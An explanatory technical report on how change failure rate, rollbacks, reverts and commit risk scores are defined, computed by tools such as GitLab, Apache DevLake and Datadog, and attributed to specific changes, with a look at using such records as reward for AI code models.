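# Change failure rate, rollbacks and commit risk scores: what they measure, how they are gamed, and whether they can reward AI-authored code

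## How a code change reaches production and how it is undone

Change failure rate, rollback counts and commit risk scores measure how often an organization's changes to its own software break things. Online services change constantly. The payment company Square, for instance, was deploying new code over 250 times a day when Bourget, Reyelts and Shay (2017) described one of its outages in *Incident Summary*. Most changes do no harm, but some stop customers from paying. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail in production (the live system that users depend on) and need immediate repair. A rollback count is the number of times engineers had to return the live system to an earlier version. A risk score is a model's estimate, made before a change ships, of how likely the change is to cause a failure.

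Change failure rate is best known through DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme that surveys software teams on how they build and release software. Engineers use change failure rate, rollbacks and commit risk scores to manage their own work. There is also a proposal to use the same records to train AI systems that write code, so that a system would score well when its changes keep working in production and badly when they fail. Both uses depend on what happens to a change between when a developer writes it and when it reaches customers.

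### From edit to live system

A hypothetical company pays money into people's bank accounts. Its payout service sends each instruction to a bank. If the bank returns an error, the service either tries again or marks the payout as failed. One bank has introduced a new error code, which a developer believes means "account closed". Trying again would be pointless in that case, so the developer makes a one-line change that adds the code to the list of errors the service treats as final.

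The developer submits the edit for review. Engineers call the submitted unit a commit, a pull request or, at Meta, a diff; "change" covers all three. A colleague checks it for mistakes. At Meta, reviewers suggest improvements and the developer submits revisions until the reviewers approve or reject the change, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024).

Automated tests come next, or run alongside the review. A unit test runs one small piece of code on known inputs. Here it would give the service the new error code and check that the payout ends up marked as failed. Integration tests start several services and check that they still work together. Performance tests look for lost speed or wasted memory. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an account of Meta's deployment system, describes a company tool for this that records real production traffic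 and replays it against the old and the new code. The payout change passes all the tests, but the developer also wrote the unit test, which makes the same assumption about the error code as the edit.

The developer now merges the change into the shared code repository, the master copy from which the company builds its software. The change doesn't reach users until a build system turns the code into a package that machines can run and a deployment puts that package on the machines. Many companies first try the package in a safer environment. SumUp, another payment company, has a development environment for experiments and a staging environment that mirrors production (Irikov, 2022, *Incident management at SumUp*).

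A deployment may contain one change or many. A deployment pipeline is the automated sequence of steps that builds, tests and releases code. At Meta, 55 percent of the pipelines for services that run in containers deploy every change as soon as it passes its tests, and another 42 percent deploy automatically on a fixed schedule, mostly daily or weekly. Meta's largest service, FrontFaaS, runs on more than half a million machines. Developers commit thousands of changes to it each workday, and Meta releases a new version every three hours.

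Careful teams first release a new version to a small part of the service, a practice called canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment together with an evaluation of the result. The rest of the service, called the control, stays on the old version, and engineers or their tools compare the two. Test environments never match production exactly and tests never cover every case, so some defects will get through, but a canary limits how many requests they affect. If a new version fails 20 percent of the requests it receives, releasing it to all traffic makes 20 percent of all requests fail. Releasing it to 5 percent of traffic makes only 1 percent fail (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01).

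For an ordinary web service, Google recommends comparing the canary's error rate and response time with the control's. If the canary does much worse, the deployment should pause and roll back, or a person should review it. If the two are similar, the deployment proceeds.

Larger systems repeat the step several times. FrontFaaS sends each new version first to machines that serve Meta's own employees, then to machines that serve 2 percent of production traffic, then to the rest. Other Meta services update 1 percent of their running copies, then 10 percent, then all of them. After each phase, the deployment tool usually waits for a period that Grubic and colleagues call the bake time, and checks signals such as processor load, crashes, error counts and user engagement. Limits on these signals can be absolute (processor use above 90 percent), comparative (10 percent more than on machines still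 running the old version) or relative to the signal's value when the deployment began. If a check fails, the tool by default automatically restores the old version.

The payout change goes to 5 percent of traffic for an hour on a Tuesday morning. The canary and the control look alike, so the deployment continues to every machine. Monitoring software then tracks the service's metrics and, if one crosses its limit, pages the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond at any hour. That night the bank takes its systems down for maintenance and answers every instruction with the new response code, which in fact means "try again later". The service marks thousands of good payouts as failed, and the monitoring software pages the on-call engineer.

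### Four ways to undo a change

The on-call engineer will probably think first of a rollback, which puts the previous version of the service back on the machines. The package already exists, so nobody has to write or build anything. When a new feature at SumUp left merchants unable to log in, engineers used their deployment system to restore the earlier version because, Irikov explains, undoing the change in the repository would have meant running the whole pipeline again. A rollback can be quick. In *Elevated API errors*, a report from the payment company Ryft, traffic moved to a faulty version at 5:23 p.m., developers noticed errors at 5:25, a rollback began at 5:30 and the old version was fully restored at 5:49.

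A rollback removes every change in the deployment, including the good ones. It leaves the faulty line in the repository, so the next deployment will bring it back unless someone removes it first. A rollback also restores only the software, so somebody at the payout company still has to resend the payouts that the service has already marked as failed.

Some changes cannot be rolled back. Amazon Web Services' *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses data before storing it. Once it has stored compressed data, the old version can't read that data. Amazon's engineers therefore split such a change into two deployments. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one. After checking that every server has this version, usually a few days later, they deploy a second version that writes the new format. Each deployment can be rolled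 back safely on its own, but rolling back both together is still unsafe.

A revert is a new change that undoes an earlier one in the code repository. It normally goes through review, tests and deployment like any other change, and a developer can revert a change that never went live. At the payout company, it makes sense to roll back in the night and revert in the morning, so that the next deployment doesn't include the faulty line. Not everyone uses the word this way. Grubic and colleagues often write "revert" for what this report calls a rollback, and in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) it means turning a feature off for all users.

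A hotfix is an urgent new change that repairs a fault, whereas a rollback undoes an earlier change. Square tried a rollback and then a hotfix during an outage in March 2017. At 9:55 a.m. the company began releasing changes to its customer identity service, and at 10:02 its customer authentication service began to time out. Square's engineers have a fixed rule to undo every change that preceded an incident, however unlikely a cause it seems. They had rolled back the identity service by 10:23, but the outage continued. They then found that code in the authentication service could retry a database operation up to 500 times with no pause between attempts, which overloaded the database. By 11:45 they had written, reviewed, built and tested a fix. They began deploying it at 11:48, and payments recovered at once.

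A repair by new code can take much longer when the fault is harder to notice. TrueLayer (2026), a payments company, reported a fault very like the one in the example. A change on 20 July altered its rules for retrying payouts, and its service treated some errors as final when it should have retried the payout. On 29 July the company deployed a fix that restored the old behaviour.

The last method, turning off a feature flag, needs preparation. A feature flag, or feature toggle, is a switch in the code that turns a function on or off while the software runs. If the payout developer had put the new rule behind a flag, the service would have checked the flag each time it met the new error code, and the on-call engineer could have switched the rule off within moments, leaving the rest of the deployment in place. AWS's *Implement change* recommends flags partly because a team can deploy a feature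 switched off, turn it on gradually as it would with a canary, and turn it off again without a rollback. Flags therefore separate deployment, when the code arrives on the machines, from release, when users first get the feature. They are common in large systems. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) counted 155 active flags in Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and 403 in GitLab, a platform for software developers.

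Flipping a flag and editing a configuration file are also changes to production. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google mistakenly disabled a flag that controlled how virtual machines report their state. The resulting disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). Engineers ended it by rolling back the configuration, which took 26 minutes once they began.

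### Incidents and severity levels

An incident is a disruption serious enough for an organization to record it formally. Monitoring software can send an alert, but a person often decides whether to declare an incident. *Severity Levels*, a guide from PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, sorts problems into five levels, with SEV-1 the worst. One listed ground for SEV-2 is that an employee thinks the event needs an incident response.

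| Level | Typical problem | Typical response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEV-1 | Critical failure for a large number of customers, or a security hole that exposes customer data | Major incident response, executives involved, public notice |
| SEV-2 | Critical fault that stops many customers from using the product | Major incident response |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss of function for a minority of customers, or a fault likely to grow | Urgent page to the team that owns the service; rollback if a recent deployment is involved |
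| SEV-4 | Minor fault that customers can work through, such as a delay | Low-urgency page |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault | A ticket for the owning team |

The levels match the response to the harm, so that staff wake executives for a SEV-1 but not for a misaligned button. They also determine how much risk engineers may take, since a drastic repair makes more sense when customers are already cut off. PagerDuty tells staff who are unsure between two levels to pick the higher one and discuss it afterwards. The failed payouts affected one bank among many, so they would fit SEV-3 on this scale.

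Other companies classify incidents differently. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, has three severity levels. Its *Incident management for high-velocity teams* separates the top two by whether a service is down for all customers or only some. Meta uses SEV, short for "site event", to mean the incident itself. According to Abreu and colleagues, an event counts as a SEV if a core function breaks and users have no workaround, many customers report the same critical problem, or there is an important fault in privacy, security, pricing or billing.

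Severity can change during an incident. In an outage that Square (2025) described, monitoring detected a rise in errors at 20:00 UTC, and payment problems began at 20:20. Square raised the severity at 20:30, rolled back a faulty update to its security certificates at 20:42, and had most functions working again by 21:03. After an incident like this, engineers usually write a postmortem, a review that sets out the timeline and the cause.

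### Reinforcement learning and reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. These steps repeat a very large number of times. For a model that writes code, an attempt might be a change meant to fix a bug, and the reward might be 1 if the code then passes a set of tests and 0 if it does not. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what good code is, so the choice of reward largely determines what the model learns to do.

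A record of failed changes looks attractive as a reward because it comes from real use. Tests cover the cases somebody thought of, whereas production also includes cases nobody did, such as the bank that closes for maintenance at night. The payout change would have received full marks based on its tests but a poor mark based on its rollback a day later. The data also seem to be readily available, since companies already keep deployment logs, repository histories and incident reports. Harvey notes in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* that the data already sit in several places, though joining them up takes some work. Meta has already used its incident history to train a model, but for prediction rather than reinforcement learning. The model produces risk scores and was trained on past changes that did or did not lead to a SEV.

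## Change failure rate and the metrics beside it

Managing engineers with failure records and training models on them both start from a count of failures. The best-known count is the change failure rate:

change failure rate = deployments that failed in production and needed immediate repair ÷ all deployments to production

DORA now calls this metric "change fail rate". Harvey, who leads the programme, defines it as "The ratio of deployments that require immediate intervention following a deployment" and adds that the intervention will probably be a rollback or a hotfix. The rate counts deployments rather than individual changes, so a deployment with one faulty change among thirty counts as one failure.

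The word "immediate" excludes many bugs, since teams often release software with bugs they already know about. A speaker on a podcast about DORA's findings, produced by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, said that a bug that can wait for the next release is not a change failure. At the payout company, the misread error code counts because the on-call engineer had to roll back the change that night, but a misspelt button label that the team corrects in next week's release does not.

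### The other four metrics

A team's failure rate alone is weak evidence of how the team works. A team that deployed only once last year, without trouble, has a failure rate of zero. Harvey advises teams to use several metrics with some tension between them, and DORA publishes four metrics besides the failure rate.

Deployment frequency is the number of deployments in a given period, or the time between them. Change lead time is the time from when a developer commits a change to version control until it is live. Not every tool measures from the commit. GitLab measures from the merge, according to its documentation page *DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) metrics*. If a developer commits code on Monday and merges it on Wednesday, and it goes live on Thursday, the lead time is three days by DORA's definition and one day by GitLab's.

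Failed deployment recovery time is how long a team takes to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention. In Ryft's outage, 26 minutes passed between the switch to the faulty version and the full return of the old one. This measurement, too, can start at different moments. The *DORA* documentation for Apache DevLake, an open-source tool that gathers data on software development, gives the example of a deployment that finishes at 10:00 and causes an incident at 10:20, with service back to normal at 11:00. DevLake measures from the end of the deployment, which gives a recovery time of one hour. GitLab measures how long the incident stayed open, which would be 40 minutes if someone opened it at 10:20.

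Harvey defines deployment rework rate as the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a production incident. The failure rate instead counts the deployments that broke something. If the payout company had shipped a hotfix for its error code, the original deployment would have raised the failure rate and the hotfix would have raised the rework rate.

DORA groups deployment frequency, lead time and recovery time under "throughput", the number of changes a team can move into production over a period. It puts the failure rate and the rework rate under "instability". Recovery time looks out of place among measures of speed, and DORA classified it differently until 2024.

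### How the definitions changed

DORA's first study, in 2014, tried to link what the researchers called IT performance to the performance of the whole organization. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) recounts that they began with four variables: deployment frequency, lead time, mean time to recover and change fail rate. Change fail rate did not correlate significantly with the other three, so they left it out of that year's definition of IT performance. By 2015 they had restored it and paired it with recovery time as a measure of stability.

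Mean time to recover covered every kind of outage. Suppose a team recovers from three bad deployments in 20, 30 and 40 minutes, an average of 30 minutes. Then its data centre loses power for six hours. The average rises to 112.5 minutes, although no deployment caused the power cut. In 2023 DORA renamed the metric "failed deployment recovery time" and restricted it to failures that follow a change to production. Some tools still use the older measure, including GitLab, whose "time to restore service" is based on all recorded production incidents and so would count the power cut.

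The 2023 survey also changed how respondents reported their change failure rate. According to Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, they had previously picked a range such as "0-15%" or "16-30%", but from 2023 they could give an exact number. Under the old ranges, teams with failure rates of 1% and 14% would have given the same answer.

DORA has used the label "fifth metric" twice. The programme added availability in 2018 and widened it to reliability in 2021. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* (2022) still listed reliability as "The Fifth Key Metric". Harvey now considers that label inaccurate, because reliability measures how well a service runs, while the other four measure how well a team delivers changes to it.

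DORA added the current fifth metric, deployment rework rate, in 2024. Its researchers suspected that change failure rate was a proxy for the amount of repair work a team had to do, so they began asking about repair work directly. DORA also moved recovery time from stability to throughput that year, according to RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), an article from an industry analyst firm. DORA (2025) did not describe the move from four metrics to five as official until its 2025 review, and many dashboards and guides still show four.

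DORA has not settled on one wording for the new metric. Harvey's guide to the metrics ties rework to "an incident in production". Harvey's history calls it "unplanned work to fix bugs", and the survey question covers unplanned deployments that address a "user-facing bug". Not every bug leads to a declared incident, so the guide's wording is much narrower than the other two.

### What respondents reported in 2025

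DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports survey answers that nearly 5,000 technology professionals gave between 13 June and 21 July 2025. The percentages below are shares of respondents.

| Reported rate | Change failure rate | Deployment rework rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 8–16% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
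| 32–64% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

The median respondent reported a change failure rate between 8 and 16 percent, and about 38 percent of respondents reported a rate above 16 percent. More respondents chose the 8–16 percent band than any other, partly because it is twice as wide as the 4–8 percent band. The 4–8 percent band drew more answers per percentage point.

Reported rework is higher, with about 47 percent of respondents above 16 percent. That fits RedMonk's expectation that unplanned deployments will usually outnumber outright failures. One bad deployment can need several hotfixes, and some hotfixes repair bugs that have been in the software for months.

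These figures are respondents' estimates, and DORA did not calculate them from deployment logs. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that respondents entered a value between 0 and 100 for "Approximately what percentage of changes to production or releases to users" degrade the service and then need a remedy such as a rollback, hotfix or patch. They could also answer that they did not know. Respondents might have checked a dashboard or guessed. Nearly 6 percent said that more than 64 percent of their changes fail. Some of them may work on a few large, troubled releases, and others may have misread the question.

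The question also differs from DORA's published definition. It omits the word "immediate" and requires that the service got worse, so a team could reasonably not count a deployment it rolled back as a precaution, before users noticed anything. The rework question covers the last six months, while the failure question sets no period.

Each respondent counts once, however often their team deploys, so the table shows how common each failure rate is among respondents. It doesn't show what share of all deployments fail. That share could be much higher or lower, because the teams that deploy most often contribute most of the deployments. About 55 percent of respondents said their organization deploys no more than about once a week, and 16 percent said it deploys several times a day.

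Estimates have advantages over logs. Everyone answers the same question, whatever tools they use, and people can remember failures that nobody wrote a ticket for. DORA argues that teams don't always need precision and will generally know whether their own numbers are getting better or worse. Harvey adds that connecting several systems to get exact data may not be worth the initial cost. That is sensible advice for a team tracking its own progress, but it is less useful for comparing a team at 6 percent with a team at 8 percent. An estimate of "about 10 percent" also doesn't identify which deployments failed, so anyone who wanted to reward or penalize individual changes would have to use logs.

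### Benchmark bands

For years DORA sorted respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers, and companies compared themselves against the published figures. Apache DevLake reproduces the failure rates for 2021 and 2023. In 2021, elite performers had failure rates of 0–15 percent, while the high, medium and low tiers were all at 16–30 percent. Those three tiers probably shared a range because respondents were still choosing from ranges rather than giving exact figures. In 2023, the rates were 5 percent for elite performers, 10 for high, 15 for medium and 64 for low.

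The 2023 list had no obvious place for a team with a 30 percent failure rate, so Apache DevLake set its own thresholds: elite up to 5 percent, high up to 10, medium up to 15 and low above that. A team with a steady failure rate of 12 percent would have been elite by the 2021 figures and medium by Apache DevLake's thresholds for 2023.

RedMonk argues that companies were wrong to use the tiers as benchmarks. The tiers came from cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents with similar answers. The researchers repeated the analysis each year and described the resulting groups. The 5 percent figure described the best-performing group of 2023 and was not set as a pass mark. In 2025 DORA replaced the tiers with seven team profiles, which also draw on measures such as burnout and friction at work. DORA advises comparing an application with its own past.

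### How tools compute the rate

Companies that want a failure rate from their own records usually get it from software, and different products use different formulas.

GitLab divides the number of incidents by the number of deployments to production. It uses daily totals and does not link each incident to the deployment that caused it. In GitLab's example, a team makes ten deployments, one a day, and has two incidents on the first day and one on the last. The rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3, although at most two of the ten deployments were bad.

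GitLab's *DORA CFR*, an entry in the company's public list of proposed improvements, describes this problem. If one deployment out of ten causes two incidents, the calculated rate is 0.2, when it should be 0.1. The entry also quotes a customer who asked whether 20 incidents on one release, followed by 19 clean releases, would still give a rate of 1.0. Dividing 20 incidents by 20 releases does give 1.0, or 100 percent, even though only one release was bad.

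How a dashboard summarizes daily figures can matter as much as the formula. GitLab's documentation lists the failure rate on one dashboard as a daily median for the month and on another as the percentage of failed deployments. If the median is over daily rates, the first dashboard would show zero for the ten-day example, because eight of those days had no incidents.

GitLab's formula has differed from DORA's definition since the feature was designed. GitLab's original specification, *DORA4*, describes change failure rate as the percentage of changes that degrade the service and generally require a rollback or hotfix. But it defines the calculation as incidents divided by deployments and lists counting rollbacks as out of scope, so a rollback affects GitLab's failure rate only if somebody also records an incident.

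Apache DevLake divides the number of deployments that have at least one linked incident by the number of all deployments. If two out of five deployments cause one or more incidents, the rate is 40 percent. This fixes the double counting, as long as incidents are linked to the right deployments. However, DevLake describes the metric as covering "incidents, rollbacks, or any type of production failure", while the calculation includes only incidents. Each company chooses which of its records count as incidents when it sets up the tool, so two companies that use the same formula may be counting different things.

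*Change Failure Detection*, from the monitoring software company Datadog, describes a way to identify failures without incident records. Datadog looks for deployments that repair earlier ones and marks the earlier ones as failures. If a team redeploys an older version after a newer one, Datadog treats that as a rollback. By default it also looks for changes with standard revert titles, and for "hotfix" in a change's title, label or branch name. Teams can adjust these rules and correct individual results by hand.

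Datadog's method can find failures that nobody declared as incidents, but only if the repair appears in the deployment records. If the on-call engineer at the payout company had fixed the problem by switching off a feature flag, Datadog would have had no repair deployment to detect, and someone would have had to mark the failure manually.

### One hundred deployments, several failure rates

Suppose a team makes 100 deployments in a quarter, and 12 of them go wrong. Three of the 12 cause declared incidents, and one of those three causes two, so there are four incident tickets. Engineers repair two of the three deployments with hotfixes and roll back the other. They handle the remaining nine without declaring an incident, rolling back four and shipping hotfixes for five. A data centre fault unrelated to any deployment produces a fifth ticket.

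Each hotfix is a deployment, so the 100 deployments include seven hotfixes. The team does not log rollbacks as deployments.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate by DORA's wording | (3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Failure rate by tickets, as in GitLab | (4 + 1) ÷ 100 | 5% |
| Failure rate by deployments correctly linked to an incident, as in Apache DevLake | 3 ÷ 100 | 3% |
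| Rework rate, counting unplanned work to fix bugs | (2 + 5) ÷ 100 | 7% |
| Rework rate, counting only repairs after an incident | 2 ÷ 100 | 2% |

The 5 percent figure is closer to 12 percent than the 3 percent figure is, but only because it counts one bad deployment twice and includes a fault that no deployment caused. Three more data-centre faults would raise it to 8 percent with no change in the quality of the team's code. The 3 percent figure has neither error, but both figures leave out the nine deployments that engineers had to repair without declaring an incident.

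Datadog's method could find all 12 failures if developers labelled every hotfix. Datadog treats a rollback as a deployment, so if its total includes the five rollbacks, the rate would be 12 ÷ 105, or 11.4 percent. If nobody labelled the hotfixes, it would detect only the five failures that ended in a rollback, and the rate would fall to 4.8 percent. Faros, another vendor of engineering data, divides incidents by pull requests instead of deployments, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the 100 deployments had contained 300 pull requests, the five tickets would give a rate of 1.7 percent.

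These differences change how the team compares with others. At 12 percent, it is a medium performer by Apache DevLake's 2023 thresholds and near the middle of DORA's 2025 respondents. At 3 percent, it is elite by DevLake's thresholds and in the best sixth of DORA's respondents. The 3 percent comparison is less fair, because DORA asked respondents about any change that degraded the service and needed a remedy, whether or not anyone had declared an incident. A rate calculated from incidents alone will tend to compare favorably with the rates they reported.

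The two rework rates differ because five of the seven hotfixes repaired bugs that nobody had declared as incidents. Both rates are lower than the 12 percent failure rate, whereas RedMonk expects the rework rate to be higher than the failure rate, and the 2025 survey found that it was. This team fixed five of its failures by rolling back, and it does not log rollbacks as deployments, so neither rework rate includes those five repairs.

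## What counts as a failed change, and which change is blamed

In the last example, 12 of the team's 100 deployments failed, and the tools disagreed only about how to count those 12. Real records don't come with a list of failures. Somebody has to decide whether a change failed and, if several changes went live close together, which one caused the failure.

### Faulty, harmful, reverted and blamed changes

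People use "bad change" for four different things. A faulty change contains a mistake that will make the software do the wrong thing under some condition that can really occur. A harmful change has made things worse for users. A reverted change is one that somebody has undone, for any reason, in the repository or by rolling back the live system. A blamed change is one that a person or a program has named as the cause of a failure.

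The payout change was all four, but at different times. It was faulty from the moment the developer wrote it and became harmful on Tuesday night, when the bank went down for maintenance. The on-call engineer then rolled it back, and the team would have named it as the cause in a postmortem. If the bank had postponed its maintenance and the developer had noticed the mistake on Wednesday, the change would still have been faulty but would have harmed nobody.

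Companies have no log of faults or harm, so most metrics use logged reverts and incidents with a named cause as evidence of both. Sometimes researchers make this substitution openly. *Adapting Bug Prediction Models to Predict Reverted Commits at Wayfair* (2020) adapted models that flag bug-prone files so that they predict which commits developers will revert, because such predictions help developers find urgent production bugs sooner.

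Even reverts are not easy to count. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, has a script called *revert checker* that finds reverts by looking for standard phrases in commit messages. According to a comment in the code, it should catch "something like 80%" of them, since developers don't all word their messages the same way.

### Six hard cases

Square's rule of undoing every change that preceded an incident will sometimes remove sound code. The rule is sensible when payments are down, because an unnecessary rollback usually does much less harm than a longer outage. But each sound change that engineers undo adds to the rollback count, and Datadog would mark its deployment as a failure because an older version replaced a newer one. DORA's definition doesn't settle whether such a deployment failed, because engineers did intervene immediately but the deployment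 turned out not to need it.

Developers often revert a change, correct it and submit it again. The repository then contains three changes (the original, the revert and the corrected version) for one piece of work that ended well. A count of reverts includes this work once. Under DORA's definition, the original change is a failure only if it went live and needed urgent repair, and deploying the revert adds to the rework rate only if it was done in response to a production incident. Datadog ignores the original and its revert if they go out in the same deployment, which is reasonable because users never had the faulty version.

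If the bank's maintenance had happened during the payout change's canary hour, the deployment tool would have restored the old version after a few failed payouts. The change would have been faulty and slightly harmful, but the release process would have worked as intended. Whether the halted rollout counts as a failed deployment depends on whether a canary counts as a deployment to production. Apache DevLake's published failure-rate query includes only production deployments with the result "success". If the pipeline records the halted rollout as unsuccessful, the query leaves it out of both the failures and the total.

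When a team fixes a failure by turning off a feature flag, there is no revert, rollback or hotfix, so a count of those will miss the failure. DORA's definition covers it, because somebody had to intervene. *Change failure rate*, documentation from the vendor Sleuth, treats a flag change as a change in its own right and includes it in the rate, because flags can cause failures just as code can. If flag changes also enter the total, they can lower the rate. A team with 10 failures in 100 deployments has a failure rate of 10 percent, but if it also makes 100 flag changes without a failure, the rate falls to 5 percent.

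Some faults stay in the software for weeks until a developer repairs them in an ordinary release. For example, a rounding error might overcharge thousands of customers by a cent each. Nobody declares an incident or reverts anything, and the repair is neither immediate nor unplanned, so the failure rate, the rework rate and the revert count all miss the fault, even if nobody misclassifies anything on purpose. Answers to DORA's survey question might still include it, since the question omits the word "immediate".

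The hardest case is two changes that are harmless alone but cause a failure together. Suppose a bank blocks any sender that repeats an instruction more than three times in ten seconds. The payout service waits ten seconds for an answer and tries twice. One developer raises the number of tries to five, which is safe because the tries are ten seconds apart. Another cuts the wait to two seconds, which is safe with only two tries. With both changes live, the service sends five requests in eight seconds and the bank blocks it. Undoing either change would end the problem, so whichever one the engineers undo will probably be recorded as the cause. Some tools can't represent shared blame. When GitLab calculates recovery time, it assumes that each incident belongs to only one deployment.

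| Case | Count of reverts and rollbacks | DORA's definition | Apache DevLake | Datadog's default rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precautionary rollback of sound code | Yes | Unclear | Only with a linked incident | Yes |
| Revert, then corrected resubmission | Yes, once | Yes, if the first version went live and needed urgent repair | Only with a linked incident | Yes, unless the change and its revert ship together |
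| Fault stopped at the canary stage | Yes | Unclear | No, if the pipeline marks the deployment as unsuccessful | Only if the canary appears in the deployment records |
| Feature switched off by flag | No | Yes | Only with a linked incident | No |
| Fault repaired weeks later | No | No | Only with a linked incident | No |
| Two harmless changes that fail together | Yes, for the change that engineers undo | Yes, but it doesn't say which change failed | The deployment linked to the incident | The deployment that engineers undo |

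### Matching failures to changes by time

Many entries in the table depend on linking an incident to a deployment. The easiest way to do this is to blame whatever went live most recently. In the DevLake discussion *Calculate Change Failure Rate and Failed Deployment Recovery Time*, the user csepulveda describes a company that marks a deployment as failed based on when someone opened the issue. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same idea in an AI system that investigates incidents. The system's instructions rank configuration changes made within minutes before an alert as the most likely causes.

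Datadog also relies on the order of deployments. It attributes the failure behind a hotfix to the deployment immediately before it. When a team deploys versions 1, 2 and 3 and then goes back to version 1, Datadog attributes the failure to version 2, the first deployment after the restored version. If only version 3 was faulty and the engineers went back two steps to be safe, Datadog counts version 2 as the failure and version 3 as a success.

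The timing of a failure is decent evidence of which change caused it. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that most catastrophic problems in Microsoft's Azure cloud appear within an hour of a rollout. But it also reports more than 300 deployments a day across Azure, with about 45 percent of clusters (groups of machines) receiving several on the same day. Hardware faults and network timeouts also happen all the time, and some will follow a deployment by chance. At the payout company, a deployment by another team at nine on Tuesday evening would have seemed a much more likely cause than the one that had been running without apparent trouble since the morning.

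### Gandalf: matching by time and place

Microsoft built Gandalf to find which rollout caused a set of faults and stop it before it spreads. The system sorts error messages into types and forecasts how many faults of each type to expect, based on the past 30 days. It flags a count as an anomaly if it is more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

Gandalf then holds a kind of vote. Suppose a machine receives a new version of a component at noon and crashes at 12:20. The crash is a vote against that component. If the machine had also crashed in the same way at 11:40, the earlier crash is a veto, because the new version can't have caused it. Gandalf adds up the votes over all machines in four windows (one hour after the deployment, 24 hours, 72 hours, and everything so far) and the vetoes over 72 hours. It combines them in a score:

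score = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) ÷ (B + 1))

Here Pᵢ is the number of votes in window i and B is the number of vetoes. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after a deployment count most. With 30 votes and 2 vetoes, the fraction is 29 ÷ 3, or about 9.7, and the window adds to the score. With 30 votes and 15 vetoes, the fraction is 16 ÷ 16, or 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the window adds nothing, which is right for a fault that was already common before the component was deployed.

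Gandalf uses location to rule out components. For each component, it calculates what share of the machines showing the fault received that component in the same period, and drops the component if the share is below 80 percent. Li and colleagues report that this check raised precision by 77 percent. Of the remaining components, Gandalf blames the one with the highest score, with a discount for older rollouts. A separate classifier, trained on past deployments and feedback from the teams that owned them, then decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the rollout.

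Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is normally the share of real problems that a system catches. In software on the machines that host customers' virtual machines, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures over eight months in 2018, with 92.4 percent precision. Its reported recall of 100 percent means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could have missed smaller faults without lowering that figure.

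Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage those machines. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. Its precision was therefore 37 ÷ 39, or 94.9 percent, which matches the reported figure. It caught 37 of 39 real problems, so its recall by the usual definition was also about 95 percent, but the reported recall is 99.8 percent. That figure may be the share of all deployments in which Gandalf didn't miss a problem (1,198 ÷ 1,200).

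Li and colleagues say that the component Gandalf blames may have triggered a failure without being its root cause. In one case, a faulty update to one component deleted an important folder, with no immediate effect. A customer's operating system update later touched the folder and triggered faults, and Gandalf blamed the operating system update. In another case, a rollout in one French region exposed a compatibility bug that a different component had introduced.

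People get attribution wrong too. When Gandalf stopped an update to Azure's Compute Resource Provider, which handles customers' requests for virtual machines, the team said from experience that its update had not caused the failures, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage. The team investigated further and found that its update was at fault. If the investigation had ended with the team's first answer, the company would have wrongly recorded that the update was not to blame.

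### Working back from incident reports and fixes

A postmortem is usually better evidence than a timestamp, because somebody has examined what happened. But engineers write postmortems only for incidents, and the records connecting a report to the code are often incomplete. Pope and Sillito (2026) collected 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, and extracted 1,362 action items, the follow-up work that the reports proposed. About 30 percent of the items linked to neither a task nor a code review. Some reports gave the wrong date for the incident, and some items named one task but linked to another. Even so, Wikimedia is a favorable case, because its records are public and its process is documented.

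The links that work lead mostly to repairs made after the incident, so finding the cause takes another step. The standard method, known as SZZ after its inventors' initials, takes the lines a fix changed and finds the earlier commit that last touched them. This would work for the payout change, where the fix edits the faulty line itself. It would fail if the developer had instead added a check in another file, because that file's history leads to somebody else's work.

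AI agents can search the history more widely, but they make subtler mistakes. *AgentSZZ* (2026) examined 50 cases in which an agent failed to find the right commit. In 24, the agent picked a plausible commit nearby and stopped before reaching the original one. In 11, it stopped at a later related commit, such as a follow-up or a code cleanup, and in eight it named no commit. The agent expressed high confidence in 40 of the 50 cases, so discarding the answers it was unsure of would not remove most of these errors.

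*Inquest* (2026) describes a system that reads an incident report and its logs and ranks the files likely to contain the fault. In 68.6 percent of 26,544 incidents, the file it ranked first was one that the eventual fix changed. This score may not measure how often the system finds the fault. The paper calls the changed files a proxy for the cause, since developers also strengthen or tidy other files while they make a repair.

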